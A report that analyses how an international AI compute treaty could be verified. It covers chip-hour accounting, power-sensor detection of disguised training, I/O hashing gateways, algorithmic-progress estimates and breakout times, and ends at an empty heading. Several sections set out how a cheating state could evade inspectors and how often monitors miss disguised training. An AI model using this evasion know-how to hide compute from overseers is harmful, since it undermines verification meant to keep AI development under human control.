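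The main weakness of bandwidth limits is that each group of chips remains fully usable. Running at half their rated speed, 128 H100s would take about 91 days to reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty, without exchanging anything with other groups. A group of 16 could still hold a model the size of Llama. It would need two years to reach that limit, but only 73 days to reach 10²³ FLOP, the draft's limit on further training of old models. A group of 128 would need about 250 years to reach a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP. Bandwidth limits therefore suit a treaty with a high ceiling much better than the one MIRI later drafted.

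Scher and Thiergart want researchers to develop inference-only chips, which would be easier to police. MIRI noted in March 2026 that a market has grown for chips specialized for inference, but that a determined state might be able to train on them anyway.

### Two questions and six layers

The remaining methods examine the work the chips do. Baker and colleagues, writing for the American research institute RAND in July 2025, reduced the task to checking whether the declared uses of AI chips comply with the rules and whether there are any undeclared uses.

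A cheat could evade the ban in four ways: by filing a false declaration, by truthfully declaring forbidden work that inspectors fail to notice, by running undeclared work on chips that inspectors know about, or by running it in a data center they have never found. The cheat would choose the least risky of these, so excellent checks on three would not make up for a poor check on the fourth.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each layer would cover all four routes if governments built it fully, so the layers could back each other up.

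| Layer | How it would work | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip signs a record of the work it has done | It can report everything the chip does | Inspectors must trust the chip's designer and factory |
| Network taps | Separate devices copy the data passing between chips, for comparison with the declaration | Owners could add some versions to existing chips | The strongest versions need new hardware beside the chip |
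| Physical sensors | Meters measure power and other signals, and trusted machines re-run samples of the declared work | Owners could add them to existing chips | The measurements are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations in confidence | Simple, with many precedents | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and compare their answers | Simple, with many precedents | Depends on how well people lie |
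| National intelligence | Each state spies on the other | Needs no cooperation | Third parties cannot easily check the findings |

The RAND plan is for activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. About 130 H100s could exceed MIRI's limit in 90 days, so a treaty that strict would need closer checks than most of these layers were designed to provide. Baker and colleagues think the chip features and network taps might work at a smaller scale, but they doubt that the sensors would, because a small project could fit within the measurement error.

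### Accounting for every chip-hour

Re-running samples of work began as a way to check training. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the researcher Yonadav Shavit adapted the method for regulators in 2023 from an earlier technique called proof-of-learning.

In Shavit's version, software built into the chip saves a snapshot of the model's weights from time to time. It computes a hash of each snapshot, a short code that would change if anyone altered the data, and sends the hash to a server the inspectors trust. The operator keeps the snapshots, the training data and the code. Later the inspectors pick some chips at random and ask the operator to account for their hashes. Trusted machines load one snapshot, repeat the declared training from there, and check whether they arrive at approximately the next snapshot. Inspectors could check inference similarly by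 running a sample of recorded questions through the declared model.

A successful match is good evidence that the declared work took place, though Baker and colleagues say that inspectors would need further tests to rule out fabricated records. It does not show that the chips did nothing else. For that, the inspectors have to account for the chips' time:

Unexplained chip-hours = total chip-hours − confirmed work − confirmed idle time

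A data center that runs 10,000 H100s for 90 days uses 21.6 million chip-hours. A training run at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 280,000 chip-hours, so inspectors would have to account for 98.7 percent of the total to rule one out. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 280 million chip-hours, thirteen times what the site could supply in that time.

Inspectors also have to decide how long each declared job should have taken, since an operator could declare a real job but overstate its length. Baker and colleagues list modeling such jobs among the unsolved problems.

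Re-running the work exposes the operator's most valuable secrets, because the trusted machines need its code, data and weights. Shavit considered cryptographic proofs that would reveal none of this, but judged them too inefficient for large training runs and instead proposed a neutral computing cluster that both sides trust. In one possible design, described by Baker and colleagues, the inspecting side supplies and guards the computers so that it can trust the result. The operator's side controls the building around them, blocks radio signals, searches people as they leave, and lets out little more than the result of the check.

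### What the power cable reveals

Sensors could help inspectors notice undeclared work. During training, a chip runs each batch of data forward through the network, works backward to calculate the gradients, and then updates the parameters. Inference uses only the forward step. During the update, the chip mostly moves data in and out of memory, so its power use briefly drops in a recognizable way.

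Chips already take some readings that help show what they are being used for. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected nine standard readings once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, from nine models of Nvidia chip. Their program used these readings to distinguish training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. The readings reveal no code, weights or data, and collecting them does not slow the chip. When the researchers disguised training in ways the program had not seen, its accuracy on the hardest cases fell to between 43 and 87 percent.

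The program also wrongly flagged about 3 percent of other work as training. At a site with 10,000 chips all running inference, checking each chip once would produce roughly 300 false alarms. The larger problem is that the owner controls the software that reports these readings. A cloud company could use the readings to monitor its customers, but a foreign inspector would first need hardware that protected the readings from tampering.

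An outside sensor avoids that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a coil around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, which covered 17 AI models and 25 kinds of other work. Their program separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not seen before. They then disguised training in four ways. For three of the disguises, the program detected the training at least 99 percent of the time, without having seen the disguise before. For the fourth, it detected the training 48 to 88 percent of the time, and an extra rule for recognizing the update step in training raised this to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

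Programs like these learn to recognize training, but Scher and Thiergart suggested learning to recognize the permitted work instead. An inspector would review the code once, record the chip's power use while it ran, and afterwards treat any departure from the recording as suspicious. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this in November on one H200 running a small model. The monitor flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second stretches that contained training, including disguised training. In a continuous test it caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

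If that rate held for each of 10,000 chips, inspectors would get about 27,000 false alarms a day. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate from, but a real site would clearly need a stricter rule for when to respond. The original recording matters even more. When Kimpson left out a type of permitted work, the monitor raised the alarm almost constantly, so the mistake was obvious. But if the recording included some training, the monitor could miss more training with no sign of a mistake. Inspectors would therefore need firm control over that recording.

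Power use alone is a poor guide to how much computation took place, because the energy a chip uses for one operation depends on the type of number, where the data are stored and the chip's voltage. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured this variation on Nvidia A100s. In the worst case, a power record alone could not rule out hidden work as large as the machine's entire capacity for its declared work. When inspectors could also re-run the declared work and hold the operator to other restrictions, the best result limited hidden work to about 6 percent of capacity.

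In a data center with 10,000 H100s, 6 percent equals 600 chips, more than four times the number needed to break MIRI's limit in 90 days. A state would need a site with over two million chips to hide the 130,000 needed for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP within the same 6 percent. Together, power meters and re-running could help considerably to enforce a high limit, but a low limit would also require another method.

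Sensors could also be used for spying. Researchers have worked out the design of a neural network from the magnetic field around a chip, so an operator would have reason to object to a foreign sensor coil on every cable. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on one simple sensor design, take samples apart to check them, keep the sensors off the internet and limit how much data leaves the site. Fitting a sensor to each chip would mean making and installing millions, while using one for each cabinet would be cheaper but less precise.

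### A record of everything that goes in and out

A cheat gains little from hidden work unless the results can leave the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) proposes recording all the data that enter or leave a data center. Every cable to the outside world would pass through a gateway device, which would compute hashes of the data and send only those to the inspectors. The operator would keep the original data.

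The inspectors could later pick hashes at random and require the operator to send the corresponding data to a secure facility. Machines there would check that the data match the hash and rerun the work that supposedly produced them, without the inspectors ever reading the data. The designers calculate that 3,200 random checks would give a 96 percent chance of catching an operator who had misreported one record in a thousand.

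Normally both sides would have to trust the processor inside such a device, and a processor is very hard to check for hidden functions. Cankaya and colleagues avoid the need for this trust by letting each side watch the other's equipment. Optical splitters, passive pieces of glass that divide a beam of light, give the operator an exact copy of everything sent to the inspectors, so the operator can confirm that only hashes leave. The gateway also replaces the parts of each message that could carry a hidden signal, using random numbers to which both sides contribute, and sends messages on a fixed schedule.

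The gateway does not prevent a hidden training run inside the building, and it cannot detect a separate, undeclared connection, so other inspectors would have to guard the site. Some hidden data could also get through the gateway itself. In the designers' worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. They expect such leaks to shrink as developers make AI models give exactly the same output each time, which would allow stricter checks. So far the designers have tested the gateway only in a software simulation, but they think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

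### Checks inside the chip

A chip could also provide evidence of how it was used. Many chips have secure boot, which lets them start only with approved system software. Some AI chips also have Confidential Computing, which keeps data encrypted so that only an agreed program can read it. With both, a chip could sign a certificate stating which code and data had produced a model. Inspectors could test the model without seeing its weights, and the operator would not see the test questions.

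Britain's AI Security Institute has already used Confidential Computing to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. Checking on a hostile government would be much harder than running a pilot with willing partners. Baker and colleagues expect that experts could break the security features in current chips. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's comparable technology. Manufacturers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing just four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

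The United States and China would also have to trust chips designed by each other's companies. Scher and Thiergart think it would be easier to put a second, simpler processor next to the AI chip, in a case that reveals or resists tampering. They estimated in 2024 that one version could be ready in under two years and could be used with existing chips. Ansari points out that nobody has published how much this setup would slow down the AI chip.

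Ansari also argues that the protection does not have to be perfect. A state with a good laboratory could probably alter a single chip, but altering thousands one by one would be impractical. The standard should be that tampering leaves evidence, as it does with the IAEA's seals. A flaw inserted at the factory would be more dangerous, because every chip from that production line would have it.

Chips could also be designed to block forbidden work, which would enforce the rules as well as check compliance. Baker and colleagues warn that whoever controlled such a feature could abuse it, and they suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of it.

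### Employees, and what the models are asked to do

Baker and colleagues consider whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work the layers of verification that could be used with little preparation. These would also help protect the technical checks. An expert with chip manufacturing experience told the researchers that changing an existing chip's design normally requires several layers of approval, so many people would know about an attempt to insert a flaw.

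To protect trade secrets, the two sides would agree in advance on a narrow set of questions. An employee could say whether a declaration was false without explaining how the company trains its models. Baker and colleagues advise against developing better lie detectors for the interviews, because governments could easily misuse them.

Scher and Thiergart also suggested training AI models to refuse to help break international agreements. They estimated that development would take between 1 and 100 years, with a question mark after the 100. A government that wanted to cheat could also remove the behavior from its own copies of the models.

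Telling inference from training may not be enough if a permitted model can do AI research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers having a program read all the models' inputs and outputs to look for forbidden research. This would be far more intrusive than measuring power use, because the program would read users' private conversations. It would also give high confidence only if inspectors monitored virtually every relevant group of chips, since a finished model can run on so few chips. A government could do the research at a small hidden site, and checks on declared chips would not reveal it.

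### How close the methods are to use

Researchers have made three broad estimates of how ready these methods are. Baker and colleagues give no date, but say states could probably get around the chip features, taps and sensors until there is substantial progress on a long list of problems.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concluded that states could not yet verify rules on data-center computation but could after five years of serious effort. This conclusion rests on pessimistic assumptions, including that developers could split training among small sites with little loss. The plan requires special checking hardware in data centers and a jointly verified data center that can run confidential computations.

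Ansari rated methods separately in April 2026:

| Method | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Usable now |
| Recognizing training from power use and similar signals | Usable now if the operator cooperates, near-term if the operator may cheat |
| Network limits outside the chip | Near-term |
| Re-running training to confirm it | Needs research and development |
| Counting operations inside the chip | Needs research and development |
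| Guard processor in a sealed case | Needs research and development |
| Network limits built into the chip | Speculative |
| Training that starts only when several governments sign | Speculative |

Ansari concludes that the methods a treaty most needs are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that a feature for counting operations inside the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop, followed by another four years before enough chips have it. The total of five and a half to eight years is somewhat longer than Harack and colleagues' five. Their Oxford plan puts much of the checking in separate devices, so it does not have to wait for new chips to replace old ones.

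Scher and Thiergart also thought in 2024 that most methods needed years of research, but that physical access could often substitute for technology. If a government let foreign inspectors into its data centers at any time, they could check cables, cameras and power switches with existing equipment. If it allowed less access, a treaty would depend more on devices that engineers have not yet built.

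In an April review, Ansari found no systematic test of how well programs recognize disguised training. By the end of November, three sensor experiments had tested this, but two used a single H200 and the third covered machines with at most eight chips. Nobody has published a similar test on a working data center with thousands of chips.

Funding has also been scarce. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for research on guard processors, and expected another $2 million to $10 million for this and related hardware after 2025's announcements. Together, these sums are less than a tenth of what the IAEA spends on safeguards in a year. Baker and colleagues recommend building prototypes and running pilots, then inviting the best available experts to try to break them, before manufacturing the devices in large numbers.

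## How long would a limit on hardware hold?

Ansari cites an estimate that it may take five and a half to eight years before enough chips can count their own operations for inspectors. By then, the same number of operations will train a more capable model, because developers keep finding more efficient training methods. A treaty with a fixed limit in FLOP would therefore allow more capable AI each year, unless its members kept lowering the limit or slowed research into those methods.

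### Getting more from the same computation

Researchers call these improvements algorithmic progress, although better training data contribute too. Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a figure they take from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues. At that rate:

Computation needed after t years = computation needed today ÷ 3ᵗ

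A model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁴ ÷ 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10²² FLOP after three years. Sixteen H100s, the most that the MIRI draft lets an owner keep undeclared, do about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second at half speed. They would then train the model in 27 days, compared with two years today.

To keep undeclared chips as harmless as they are now, the treaty's members would have to cut the 16-chip limit by two-thirds every year. After four years, the limit would be a fifth of an H100, less than one RTX 4090 gaming card.

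Lawful training would also become more powerful. In three years, a run just under the MIRI limit would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, well above the ceiling that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose. The looser treaties would last only a little longer. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 130,000 H100s for 90 days. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, an equivalent run would need only 10,000 H100s after about two years and four months, and satellite searches start to miss data centers at around that size.

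*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of about three to four times a year, close to MIRI's figure. Other recent estimates are higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put the scores of 179 models on 38 tests onto a single scale of capability. They used three generations of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability extra computation buys, and attributed the remaining improvement to better methods. Their central estimate is that the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50. The range is wide because the result depends on which Llama generation is used. Llama 2 implies a fourfold yearly fall and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold one.

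In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho's best guess was that algorithms improve tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how fast the minimum computation used to reach a given capability has fallen. The weighted average is 60-fold a year, and the median, which a few extreme cases affect less, is 16-fold.

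| Estimate | Yearly fall | FLOP needed in three years for what takes 10²⁴ today | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 3.4 days |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 10²¹ | 17.5 hours |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 4.3 hours |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | 5 minutes |

The bottom rows are hard to believe as forecasts, and even the first row assumes that the yearly rate stays constant for three years, that it applies to a run on 16 chips as much as to a run on thousands, and that test scores fairly measure what makes a model dangerous. Ho warns that developers sometimes tune models to do well on tests, which makes progress look faster than it is. But the published estimates also miss much of the progress in post-training, which makes progress look slower than it is.

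### Why progress might slow under a ban

Some algorithmic improvements help large training runs far more than small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that doubles efficiency in a run of 10¹⁵ FLOP but increases it a thousandfold in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) describes experiments in which the efficiency gain from the transformer, the field's biggest advance and the design behind nearly all of today's language models, grew with the amount of computation used. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the design it replaced at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The same research suggests that at very small scales, a decade of algorithmic progress may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the gain from better chips.

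If this is right, part of the measured progress came from developers making their runs bigger, and a ban on bigger runs would stop that part. But the evidence is thin. Epoch AI points out that the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and the researchers extrapolated to 10²³, which is 100,000 times more compute. Ho also suspects that better data explain much of the recent progress, and better data might help small runs just as much.

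A ban would also make new methods harder to test. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the largest advances needed a lot of computation to develop and confirm. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a finding by Barnett that researchers developed about half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100s. A ban on large runs would not affect work on that scale.

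More efficient chips also make the limit harder to maintain. Scher and Thiergart cite a 1.6-fold yearly rise in computation per watt. Combined with a threefold yearly gain from algorithms, that would cut the electricity needed for a given capability 4.8-fold a year. A run that needs a 10-megawatt site today would need about 0.09 megawatts after three years, and could take place in a shipping container.

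Chips are also improving faster at running AI agents than at raw arithmetic, which is all that a count in H100-equivalents measures. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Training across many sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two ways of training a model outside a single data center. A large company can link several of its own sites, or many small contributors can pool their chips over the internet.

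The internet is normally far too slow for training large models on scattered computers. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 over ordinary home connections would take 5,000 years with standard methods, because participants would need eight days to exchange each of about 235,000 updates.

Researchers have found ways to send much less data. In *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), each site trained its own copy of the model for 30 steps before contacting the others. It then sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes, rounded to two bits each, and carried the rest over to the next round. Each exchange was more than 146 times smaller than usual and happened a thirtieth as often, so traffic fell about 4,400-fold. On a broad test of knowledge, the finished model scored 67.1 percent, against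 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model of similar size trained in the usual way. The Covenant model did worse than Llama 2 on several other tests.

Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, used weaker hardware. They trained a model called Pluralis-8B over 40 days on 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards. Each machine held only one slice of the model, and contributors joined and left throughout. Per unit of computing power, the network processed 63 percent as much text as a cluster of H100s would have.

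Training a model takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens of text, in FLOP, which gives these totals:

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Approximate FLOP | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 112 H100s at 14 sites |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | At least eight Nvidia B200s at each site |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | Mostly consumer cards |

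Training Covenant-72B took nearly half the computation that the MIRI draft would prohibit. Its participants would have had to declare their chips, since eight B200s come to about 18 H100-equivalents. Pluralis-8B would have been harder to monitor, because most of its volunteers' machines would not appear on any register. Together they passed 10²² FLOP, the threshold at which the draft requires inspectors' approval. The draft counts chips as one cluster if they work on the same job over a network, but that rule can be enforced only if someone detects the network.

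A training run spread across many sites should be easy to notice when it recruits the public, as Avraham and colleagues did with an open dashboard. A government that secretly spread a run among its own sites would not have to advertise, and the loss of efficiency probably would not deter it. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting computation 1.5-fold, and extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need six times the computation of one. By that extrapolation, the 20-site network that Scher and Thiergart imagined would need about 1.8 times as much computation as a single site, rather than the 1.3 times they assumed.

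At the end of 2025, the largest training runs that public projects had done over the internet were about a thousand times smaller than the leading companies' runs. They had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while the leading companies' runs had grown fivefold a year. Epoch AI doubts that they will catch up this decade, mainly because their organizers would struggle to gather enough chips. Folding@home, which simulates proteins and is the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have done 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days at its peak.

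That would be reassuring if a treaty only had to keep secret projects behind the leading companies, but under a fixed ceiling, their distance from the ceiling matters more. A network the size of Folding@home could pass the ceilings of MIRI and of Al Ramiah and colleagues, but would fall short of a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP by a factor of 50. Epoch AI concludes that training over the internet limits how small a model governments can regulate by watching large data centers.

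Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors may therefore have to monitor even fairly small data centers. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI expects developers to build bigger single sites before they split training runs between sites. That is a poor guide to how a cheat would behave under a ban, because a cheat would have another reason to split runs, which is to hide them from inspectors.

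Methods for training over slow connections are still improving. In November, *SPICE* (2026) described a way for each site to exchange fewer numbers with more partners, which produced better models when connections were slow. Scher and Thiergart's plan to slow the links between groups of chips allowed for a 10,000-fold reduction in training traffic, and Covenant-72B has already achieved almost half that factor. Their proposed speed limit left a further hundredfold margin, so the plan is not obsolete, but its overall margin is smaller than it was in 2024.

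### Improving models that are already public

Somebody who starts from an existing model can skip most of the computation needed for training. Sixteen H100s would need 73 days to reach the MIRI draft's cap of 10²³ FLOP on further training of old models. If post-training became three times as efficient each year, then three years later the same chips could achieve the same result in under three days.

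Nobody knows the actual rate, and Epoch AI says that companies publish too little about post-training to establish a trend. But one very large advance was training models to reason through a problem before answering. A 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* found that on some benchmarks this helped as much as the transformer had.

This kind of training is also easy to spread out. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to favor the better ones. Most of the computing goes into producing attempts, which is inference and needs little communication between machines. In a run called INTELLECT-2, more than 800 machines produced attempts for further training of QwQ-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A check that only distinguishes inference from training would not identify most of those machines as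 part of a training run.

Developers can also use old models to train new ones through distillation, in which a small model is trained to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original model's performance and took about 3 percent as much computation to train. Under a ban, every public model would remain available for this. The MIRI draft would count the computation that adjusts the new model's weights, but it does not clearly count the computation the old model uses to produce the training material.

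### Restricting research

In response, Scher and colleagues propose restricting the research as well as the hardware. They worry about the steady yearly gains, but even more about sudden ones, which could make a hardware limit useless with little warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

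The draft treaty restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, training methods that would work outside monitored sites, chip manufacturing, and more powerful or efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modeling, would stay legal. The treaty's technical staff would classify restricted research as either controlled, meaning it could continue under monitoring, or prohibited. Members could not fund, teach, publish or host prohibited research.

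The draft's list of approved methods is meant to make this enforceable. Anyone training a model with more than 10²² FLOP must use only methods on the list, which can cover the model's design, its training algorithm and the preparation of its data. Inspectors can then object to a method because it is new, without having to prove that it is dangerous. An unfamiliar technique in the code would also suggest that somebody had been doing forbidden research. But the list doesn't help inspectors find training runs that nobody declares.

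The draft proposes monitoring researchers through interviews, checks on where they work, and auditors stationed inside high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But around 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI. One precedent is a center founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills.

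*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Aaron Scher, June 2026) catalogs 28 verification mechanisms and ranks them by informal judgments of cost and benefit. Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the best ways to find secret projects. One model for rewarding whistleblowers is the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

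For organizations that inspectors already know about, Scher favors automated checks. An AI system could read a company's code and report only whether it contained forbidden research, so no foreign inspector would see the rest. Inspectors would have to be sure that the system had reviewed all the code and that nobody had tricked or sabotaged it. Scher also gives a high ranking to reviewing declared training runs for new methods. A secret group might invent a technique on a few hidden chips, but it would want a large cluster to exploit it, and inspectors would be watching most large clusters.

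Nobody has measured how much such restrictions would slow progress, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave the question to future research. Scher guesses that banning the research would cut the effort devoted to it to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, a threefold gain would take 10 to 100 years. At the faster rate, the computing needed for a given capability would still fall 27-fold during a 30-year halt, so the treaty's members would have to keep lowering their limits, though much more slowly.

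### Objections to restricting research

Scher and colleagues call research bans controversial and normally a bad idea, but they argue that hardware limits will fail without one and that the ban they propose would leave most science alone. They point out that since 1946 American law has treated nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment anyone produces it. But the Supreme Court has never decided whether that rule is compatible with free speech, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have settled it. They also cite the old American controls on cryptography, which are not an encouraging precedent, since the same techniques now protect ordinary online payments.

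The forbidden field is also hard to define. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 in a paper on machine translation, which looks like research on a particular application. Scher concedes that predicting where research will lead is inherently difficult, and the catalog does not recommend what a treaty should forbid. If Ho is right about data, much of the danger may come from better training material, which Scher says inspectors could find hard to detect. The draft lets the technical staff answer researchers' questions and change which research is forbidden. In an emergency, their director could make such a change immediately, for up to 30 days, without the Executive Council's approval. That would help the rules keep up with new research, but a project that was legal when a scientist began it could be forbidden a week later.

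Surveillance is a more serious objection, because a government could use the same tools to control its scientists for other reasons. Scher's list includes lie detectors, secured workplaces and software that monitors employees' computers, and Scher warns that bad actors could use some of the mechanisms for political repression.

Scher and colleagues reply that an unrestricted race carries a larger authoritarian risk, since it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They also suggest safeguards, such as narrow legal powers and control by several countries. This answer is reasonable for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but it is less reassuring to a researcher whose own government sits in on the interviews, as the draft would allow. Whistleblower programs raise this problem least, which is another reason to rely on them first.

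All of these measures depend on people doing the research, but AI systems increasingly do it too. Epoch AI reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex, a coding tool, completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8 percent of working days in mid-2026, up from about 2 percent a year earlier. Scher expects that by the time a treaty took effect, AI systems might be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it. Inspectors can't interview these systems or expect them to defect. If AI systems did all the research, a secret project would need chips but no longer human experts.

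Scher replies that monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. A treaty could also restrict chips to running approved models or limit how much computer code is used to train new models. These measures work only on chips that inspectors have found and models that have not already leaked.

A hidden group of AI researchers might still need large experiments to make large advances, if the evidence on scale is correct. Epoch AI considers that plausible but unsettled, and notes that automated researchers might find ways around a shortage of hardware. Scher and colleagues say that once a model can do much of the work of AI development, a treaty has to control how people run models as well as how they train them. Their draft treaty does not try to control how people run models, because it assumes governments will act before such a model exists.

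## Would a violation be caught in time to respond?

Checks on chips, sites and research would help only if governments learned of a violation early enough to stop it. How early depends on breakout time, which is how long a state would take to reach the prohibited result after deciding to break an agreement. If a state needs two years and inspectors usually take six months to notice, other governments will usually have a year and a half to act. If it needs three months, the inspectors will usually notice too late. The IAEA's timeliness goals for nuclear material rest on the same reasoning.

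### How quickly a large site could break the limit

At half its rated speed on 8-bit numbers, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents does about 9.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. The time it would need to reach the lowest and highest of the proposed ceilings is:

10²⁴ ÷ (9.9 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 10,100 seconds, or 2.8 hours

10²⁷ ÷ (9.9 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 10.1 million seconds, or 117 days

The site could therefore pass the MIRI draft's limit before any inspector had filed a report. If the site was undeclared, the draft's procedure would take much longer than the run. A government accused of a violation has five days to answer the complaint. If the answer is unsatisfactory and the Executive Council immediately approves an inspection, the government has another 24 hours to let the inspectors in. In those six days the site could do about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 50 times the limit.

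Scher and colleagues set the limit with a margin of safety, so passing it would not be a catastrophe in itself. The more important question is how long a violator would then need to train a dangerous system. Nobody can say precisely, because nobody knows how much training such a system would take. The table shows how much the estimated time varies for the same site. The last column assumes that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use.

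| If a dangerous system takes | Training time today | Training time after three years of better methods |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 28 hours | 1 hour |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 12 days | 10 hours |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 117 days | 4 days |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 3.2 years | 43 days |

A real project would take longer than its final training run, since developers also need time for experiments, failed attempts and post-training. But a state could do some of that work before it did anything inspectors would notice. Other governments would have years to respond only in the bottom row's scenario, and better methods would cut that time to weeks.

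### Setting limits by warning time

The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having a bomb. *AI breakout time* (2026) proposes a similar rule for AI. Negotiators would cap AI capability at a level from which even a skilled, well-funded team would need two to three years to build dangerous AI, meaning AI that can fully automate its own improvement or help someone carry out a biological attack. The estimate could easily be wrong, so the target is long enough that the true time would probably still be at least a year.

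The proposal sets its limit well below the dangerous level because AI progress speeds itself up. A capable model helps its developers build the next one, so the last stage before a dangerous system would probably be the quickest. Uranium enrichment is different, since having half the uranium for a bomb doesn't help a state enrich the other half.

A warning time of two to three years may already be hard to get. In September 2026, *AI breakout time* guessed that AI that fully automates its own improvement was only one to two years away at the current pace. It suggests gaining time by allowing each developer fewer chips and deleting the weights of the most capable models. Deletion could set developers back only as far as the best public models, which were six to eight months behind. On these guesses, deletion alone would bring the warning time to about 1.5 to 2.7 years. Because no government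 can prove to a rival that it has deleted every copy of a file, most of the gain would have to come from limits on chips.

The warning time can also shrink during a pause. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two rival countries that both stop improving their AI, with one of them six months ahead. If the follower secretly continues, the leader can keep its lead only if:

time to detect the violation + time to respond < time the follower needs to catch up

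A follower that starts cheating at the beginning of the pause would need 12 months to catch up. But Gan assumes that computing capacity keeps doubling every six months, so a follower that starts a year into the pause would need 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years would need 5.7. Inspectors who take ten months to find a secret project would be fast enough at first but too slow a year later. A cap on chip production would make the catch-up time shrink more slowly.

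Gan also finds that monitoring can deter cheating even when it would probably not catch a cheat in time. In the model's main example, a 32 percent chance of being caught in time is enough to deter the follower, because a cheat who is caught loses the benefits of the pause. At that level of monitoring, however, a follower that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Cutting this to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring, but the countries in the example would agree to pay for less than twice as much. Gan says no evidence guides the values the model assigns to survival and control, so these percentages illustrate the argument and are not predictions. A government that thought a breach might lead to extinction would want much better odds than deterrence alone requires, and would presumably pay more for them.

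### What each kind of shutdown would buy

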